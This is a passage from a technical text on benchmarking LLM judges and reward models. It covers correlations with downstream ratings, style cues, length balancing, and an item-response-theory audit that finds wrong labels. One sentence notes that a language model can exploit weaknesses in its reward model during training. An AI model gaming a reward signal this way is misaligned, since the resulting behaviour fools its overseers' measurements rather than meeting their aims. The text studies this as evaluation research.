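PPE's scores correlated with these ratings at up to 0.77, while Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation for RewardBench among the same top models. They chose those models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a positive correlation is harder to find when scores span a narrow range. PPE's 0.77 may be too high, since the researchers compared many measures and subject areas on the same nine models and the best result will partly reflect luck. With nine models, the 95% interval around 0.77 is also wide, from about 0.22 to 0.95.

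Five of the nine reward models also appear in RM-Bench's published ranking, where their averages lie within three points of one another. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 70.1%, but the language model trained with it was rated 1176. InternLM2-7B had the lowest of the five, 67.1%, and the language model trained with it was rated highest of the five, at 1204. The correlation between RM-Bench average and language model rating is −0.61. Five models are too few to count as evidence against RM-Bench, but this result doesn't support choosing a reward model because it scores a point or two higher.

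Voters' preference for long or formatted answers doesn't seem to explain the reversal. When Frick and colleagues recalculated the ratings with a correction for style, the same two models were rated 1171 and 1201.

The researchers found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. This finding is a reason to publish separate scores for each subject and style condition, though it comes from the same nine models.

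### Ranking models

None of these experiments measures how well a judge ranks models, which is the main use of judges. PPE's human votes offer some evidence. They are labelled with the names of the 20 models that wrote the responses, so Frick and colleagues could compare the ranking from each judge's verdicts with the ranking from the votes.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the Arena-Hard prompt, agreed with voters on 65.7% of pairs, and its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt from AlpacaEval, agreed with voters on nearly as many pairs (65.3%), but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.85 with theirs.

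A judge with modest accuracy can still rank models well if its mistakes fall evenly on all models, because those mistakes cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A preference for one model's style keeps raising that model's rank, however many comparisons are run. When a judge will be used to rank models, a consistent preference for headings may therefore matter more than a difference of a few points in accuracy.

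The ranking correlations barely predicted which reward models would train a well-liked language model. Accuracy on single pairs was the best predictor.

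## Checking the items for leftover cues and wrong labels

A judge's score means little if many labels are wrong or a simple cue predicts them. Builders try to prevent both problems when they make the pairs, but their filters and rewrites can create new ones, so they also need to check the finished items.

### Rules that ignore content

The easiest check is to score a few simple rules as if they were judges. One rule always picks the first response, another always picks the longer one, and a third picks the response that shares more words with the prompt. None of these rules depends on substance, so a score well above or below 50% suggests a leftover cue.

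In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) published scores for such rules alongside their benchmark, which tests whether judges change their verdicts when the same instructions are worded differently. Two of its four tasks use pairs. In the relevance task, which has 250 items, the judge picks the passage that better answers a query. The preference task has 130 pairs of responses from MT-Bench, with labels from human votes. Every pair appears in both orders.

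| Rule | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Always pick the longer | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Pick the one with more words from the query | 54.0% | – |

The researchers give a 95% interval of 47.8% to 60.0% for the last rule and acknowledge that a weak cue may remain. The true interval is wider because their calculation uses 252 verdicts from only 126 separate items, excluding ties, and the rule picks the same passage in both orders. With 126 items, the interval runs from about 45% to 62%. A score near 50% on a small benchmark therefore doesn't rule out a useful cue. Reducing the margin of error to five points takes nearly 400 items.

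An earlier build of the relevance task had a much stronger cue. To make the irrelevant passages tempting, the researchers had chosen ones that shared as many words as possible with the query. These passages contained more of the query's words than the relevant ones did, so a judge could do far better than chance by picking the passage with fewer. The researchers fixed this by choosing irrelevant passages that a search program scored about as highly as the relevant ones.

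A cue can also lie outside the responses. In another early build, a program cycled through different wordings of the instructions while alternating between correct and incorrect answers. The two cycles stayed aligned, so the wording alone predicted the label. A builder should therefore also test whether the prompt template, the source dataset or an item's position in the file predicts the label.

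### Equal length, unequal difficulty

In the MT-Bench votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, people preferred the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons. To remove this cue, the researchers discarded pairs in which the longer response had won until the longer and shorter responses had each won half of the remaining pairs.

One early build used the vote margin to decide which pairs to discard. This balanced length but left the two groups unequal in difficulty, with unanimous votes on 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other.

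Suppose a judge ignores length and is right on 90% of unanimous pairs and 60% of contested ones. It will score 0.16 × 90 + 0.84 × 60 = 65% on the first group and 0.54 × 90 + 0.46 × 60 = 76% on the second. An analyst comparing the groups would see an 11-point gap and wrongly conclude that length affected the judge's verdicts.

In the released version, the researchers matched the groups on number of votes and majority size as well as length. Each group now has 65 pairs, 49 of them with unanimous votes.

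Balancing also shrank the benchmark. Of 300 comparisons with a clear majority, the researchers removed one duplicate, 67 whose labels contradicted another comparison with the same response text, and 102 to balance length. That left 130, compared with 250 in each of the other three tasks. If the longer response wins a share p of the pairs, and p is above one half, keeping equal numbers of longer and shorter winners leaves a share 2(1 − p) of the pairs. Here p was 72% just before balancing, so 56% remained.

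When two comparisons had contradictory labels, the researchers could keep either the one with the clearer majority or the more contested one. Keeping the clearer ones would have left 106 pairs, 91% of them unanimous. They kept the contested ones, which left 130 pairs, 75% of them unanimous, because a set of easy pairs doesn't separate competent judges from mediocre ones. The drawback is that more of the labels rest on a divided vote.

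### Predicting the label from many attributes

A rule about length can miss a cue that combines several features, such as formatting, formality and level of detail. A statistical model can search for such combinations. Cao and colleagues built one to study why judges disagree, and the same method can test a benchmark.

They asked each of 21 judges to compare the two responses on 87 attributes, one at a time and in both orders. The attributes include formatting, verbosity and formality, but 11 of them concern correctness, such as factual accuracy and whether the final answer is right. The judge says only which response has more of the attribute. Let d_k be 1 if it names response A in both orders, −1 if it names response B in both, and 0 otherwise. The model then predicts the benchmark's label:

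probability that A is the better response = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w_1·d_1 + … + w_87·d_87)).

The weights w_k and the constant b are fitted to three quarters of each benchmark's pairs, and the remaining quarter is used to test the predictions. Refitting changes the weights but not the judge or its attribute comparisons, so the model can learn, for instance, that the less formatted response is usually the better one in a particular benchmark.

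The table compares each judge's own verdicts with the predictions from its refitted attributes.

| Judge | RM-Bench, own verdict | RM-Bench, refitted | JudgeBench, own verdict | JudgeBench, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.6% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 67.8% | 95.8% | 60.4% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.7% | 94.1% | 61.7% | 63.6% |

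On RM-Bench, refitting raised Mistral-Small's accuracy from well below chance to 94.1%, above the accuracy of Kimi-K3's own verdicts. Refitting left the model itself unchanged, so it did not get better at finding errors. Cao and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to clear style differences in their RM-Bench pairs, which make the labels easy to predict.

This may be a fault of their sample more than of RM-Bench, whose full set of nine comparisons per prompt gives no advantage to a rule based only on style. Cao and colleagues used 1,146 pairs, less than one per prompt. The scores before refitting suggest that most were hard pairs, in which the wrong response is the more elaborate one. Mistral-Small's 29.7% on this sample is unlikely to come from a failure to follow the output format, since it scored 87.1% on RewardBench. When most pairs are hard, a judge that prefers elaborate responses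 will score below 50%, and a model that learns to prefer plain ones will score close to 100%. A developer who trains or tunes a judge only on RM-Bench's hard pairs would have the same problem.

On JudgeBench, by contrast, refitting lowered the scores of the stronger judges, so the attributes contain less information about the label than the judges' own verdicts do, as one would expect if style hardly predicts the label. Overfitting may also have lowered the scores, since the model had to learn 87 weights from 463 pairs.

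Both results reflect correctness as well as style, because the model includes correctness attributes. Those attributes probably explain why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B improved on JudgeBench. A builder can get a style baseline by refitting the model with only attributes such as formatting, verbosity and formality, leaving out correctness and related qualities such as rigor. If the refitted model still predicts the label well on new pairs, the benchmark has a style cue.

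On IF-RewardBench, which excludes pairs with large style differences, even the full set of attributes was little help in predicting the labels. For eight of the judges, including the last three in the table, the refitted scores were between 45.5% and 54.5%. Style cues evidently don't predict those labels, but these judges' separate comparisons on correctness didn't help them find the missed requirement either.

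### Finding wrong labels from many judges' verdicts

The checks so far assume the labels are correct. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels by collecting the verdicts of 114 models on 20,986 items from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Better models should agree with a correct label more often than worse models do, so if they agree with it less often, the label may be wrong.

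*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes this relationship with a curve for each item:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

P is the chance that a model of ability θ agrees with the label. The parameter b is the item's difficulty, and the parameter a measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The curve starts near c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones.

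The audit has four steps:

1. Set aside 1,822 items that can't separate the models, mostly because every generative model gave the same answer.
2. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which generally accurate models agree with the label more often. Leaving out the other items keeps suspect labels from distorting the estimates.
3. Return to all 19,164 remaining items and fit each one's curve twice, with the abilities fixed. One version sets d to 1, so that very strong models always agree with the label, and the other sets d to 0, so that they never do.
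4. Subtract the fit of the first version from the fit of the second. A positive result flags the item.

Suppose 60% of weak models, 40% of mid-level ones and 5% of strong ones agree with a label. A curve that falls to 0 fits these figures much better than one that rises to 1, so the audit flags the item. If the figures were 50%, 50% and 70%, the rising curve would fit better, and the audit would treat the item as hard but correctly labelled.

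The audit flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it fitted. The share varied widely between parts of the benchmarks.

| Part | Flagged items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat pairs | 112 | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 23 | 21% |
| RM-Bench, easy chat pairs | 43 | 15% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 14 | 14% |
| JudgeBench, other subjects | 7 | 5% |
| RM-Bench, hard mathematics pairs | 35 | 3% |
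| RewardBench, reasoning | 4 | under 1% |

To estimate how many flags were right, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 the items along with other models' arguments for and against each label. GPT-5.4 classed each label as correct, wrong or a matter of taste. It classed the labels of 81% of the flagged items as wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out matters of taste, 95% had wrong labels.

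The audit still missed roughly two in five of the items that GPT-5.4 considered faulty. Those items come to about 550 of the unflagged ones (3%) and about 710 of the flagged ones (81%).

GPT-5.4 is also not an independent check, because it may share the preferences of the strong models that produced the flags. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this doesn't rule out preferences that all the strong models share. The researchers also read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes endorsed a label when the choice was a matter of taste.

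A builder with fewer models can use a simpler method, which is to count how many models disagree with each label. With seven models, 75% of the 100 items this method ranked most suspicious had wrong labels, compared with 71% for the more complex method. With 15 models, the more complex method's figure was 85%.

### Three sources of error

The most common errors came from the rules builders used to assign labels. For example, RM-Bench's short summaries sometimes leave out the answer. In one item, the task is to write a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The response labeled correct is one sentence that restates the task and contains no code, while the response labeled wrong includes a working program.

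The clearest cases were 27 items that never reached the curve-fitting step because no generative model agreed with their labels. Fifteen came from RM-Bench's hard chat pairs. Land and Bikel judged 22 of the labels to be wrong and the other five to be matters of taste. In one pair, the user asks how to make escargot, and the label favours a one-sentence summary over a full recipe.

Automatic checks can fail too. An RM-Bench coding problem asks for two counts, but the program marked correct returns only one because of a quirk in JavaScript, which the unit tests did not detect. In a JudgeBench mathematics pair, both responses reach the right answer, 14, and both break the instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times. Their labels differ only because of format, which is the kind of error that JudgeBench's second check was meant to remove.

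LLMBar's method for making distractors failed in a different way. In one item, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The distractor answers a related question about warping, but the causes and remedies overlap, so its advice on glue, temperature and levelling is useful. The response labelled better mostly repeats the problem, for instance by advising the user to "use a smooth printing surface".

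Other errors came from the source datasets. One JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the answer key lists 198.7 because of an error made when the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench copied that key. The two responses give 198.7 and 202.7, so both are wrong, but a judge is marked correct for picking 198.7.

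In the remaining cases, neither response was clearly better. One question asks for the most common way a virus kills a cell. The original version had four options, and the keyed answer was triggering the cell's self-destruction. MMLU-Pro added more options, including the cell bursting, which textbooks support about equally well. A judge given this pair has to choose between two defensible answers.

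### When strong models are wrong about the label

A flag alone doesn't show that a label is wrong, so someone should read the item before changing it. The audit also flagged six of the 165 questions it used from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and validated. On these questions, weak models seem to guess while strong ones converge on a plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern in the data as a wrong label. The risk of a false flag is greater for pairs with attractive distractors, because their builders want judges to make this mistake.

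The 32% for RM-Bench's hard chat pairs needs particular care because Land and Bikel told the models to prioritize several qualities, including accuracy and "level of detail". A model that chose a detailed recipe with a small mistake over a correct one-line summary was following its instructions. So some of these labels are wrong only if detail counts as substance, but others, such as the one for the missing program, are wrong by any reasonable standard.

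Faulty items therefore probably account for part of the gap between easy and hard accuracy, and they change how to read very high scores. A judge that rejected every flagged label and got everything else right would reach about 87% hard accuracy on RM-Bench, averaged over the four domains. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 93.5%, so it must have agreed with many of the flagged labels. Land and Bikel tested one model from that family, and it agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with about 38% for other reward models. The model may have been trained on benchmark items or on others made by the same rules, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not inspect the training data and treat the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

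Human review can settle some disputes over labels. Within a 990-item subset, blinded reviewers in *JEV-as-a-Judge* examined every label that either GPT-6 or the much cheaper judge JEV disputed. On the 69 disputed JudgeBench items, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. This supports using a strong judge to decide which labels people should check first. It doesn't measure how many JudgeBench labels are wrong, because the reviewers didn't examine labels that both judges accepted.

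### Why hard items have more wrong labels

Even a small share of wrong labels can account for many of a good judge's recorded errors. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and a judge picks the truly better response 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 pairs, the judge will make 48 real mistakes on the 960 correctly labelled ones. On the 40 mislabelled pairs, it will pick the better response 38 times, and each of those will be scored as an error. Wrong labels therefore account for 38 of its 86 recorded errors, or 44%.

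If e is the share of wrong labels and a is the judge's true accuracy, then

share of recorded errors caused by wrong labels = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The table assumes that 4% of labels are wrong. The last column covers the items where two equally good judges both disagree with the label, if their mistakes are unrelated.

| True accuracy | One judge's errors caused by wrong labels | Shared errors caused by wrong labels |
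|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9% | 18% |
| 90% | 27% | 77% |
| 95% | 44% | 94% |
| 99% | 80% | almost 100% |

Real judges share many mistakes, so the numbers in the last column are too high, but the trend is right. A filter like LLMBar's, which keeps only the items where judges disagree with the label, therefore collects a larger share of wrong labels as the judges improve.

JudgeBench has a milder version of this problem, because it keeps only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. If the answer key is wrong and GPT-4o always finds the true answer, every attempt is marked wrong and the question is dropped. If GPT-4o guesses, as it seems to have done with the hawk, one guess may match the wrong key and produce a pair. So the wrong keys that remain are on questions GPT-4o couldn't solve reliably, which are also the hardest for a judge to check.

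### What it costs to fix the items

Reversing a label takes little work, but it fixes an item only if the other response is better. In the hawk item, both answers are wrong, so the builder needs a new correct response. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, reversing the label would make the elaborate response the correct one, so the pair would no longer test whether a judge resists style. Rewriting the summary to include the answer would preserve the test, but someone has to check the rewrite and run the judges again.

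Removing the item takes less work but leaves a smaller benchmark. Without the 112 flagged items, the audit's hard chat pairs would fall from 349 to 237, and the margin of error at a score of 50% would grow from about 5.2 to 6.4 points, even if the pairs were independent. Deleting every item on which strong models' answers differ from the label would also raise those models' scores, even where the label was right. People should therefore confirm each fault before deleting the item.

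Reading only the flagged items keeps that work manageable. At five minutes each, the 874 flagged items would take one person about 73 hours, while all 20,986 would take about 1,750. A second reader doubles the time but helps to find pairs in which neither response is clearly better, since two careful people will often disagree about them. If each reader is wrong on 10% of items and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18% and make the same mistake on only 1%. A third person can then settle the disagreements, or the builder can drop those pairs as too ambiguous for a test. Reading a random sample of unflagged items is also worthwhile, because it is the only way to estimate how many errors the flags missed.

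Repairing or removing pairs can unbalance the groups, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found when they discarded pairs to equalise length. Most of the faulty hard chat pairs have a very short correct response, so deleting them changes how length relates to the label. The builder therefore needs to run the simple rules again on the corrected set and publish it under a new version number, because scores before and after the changes are not comparable.
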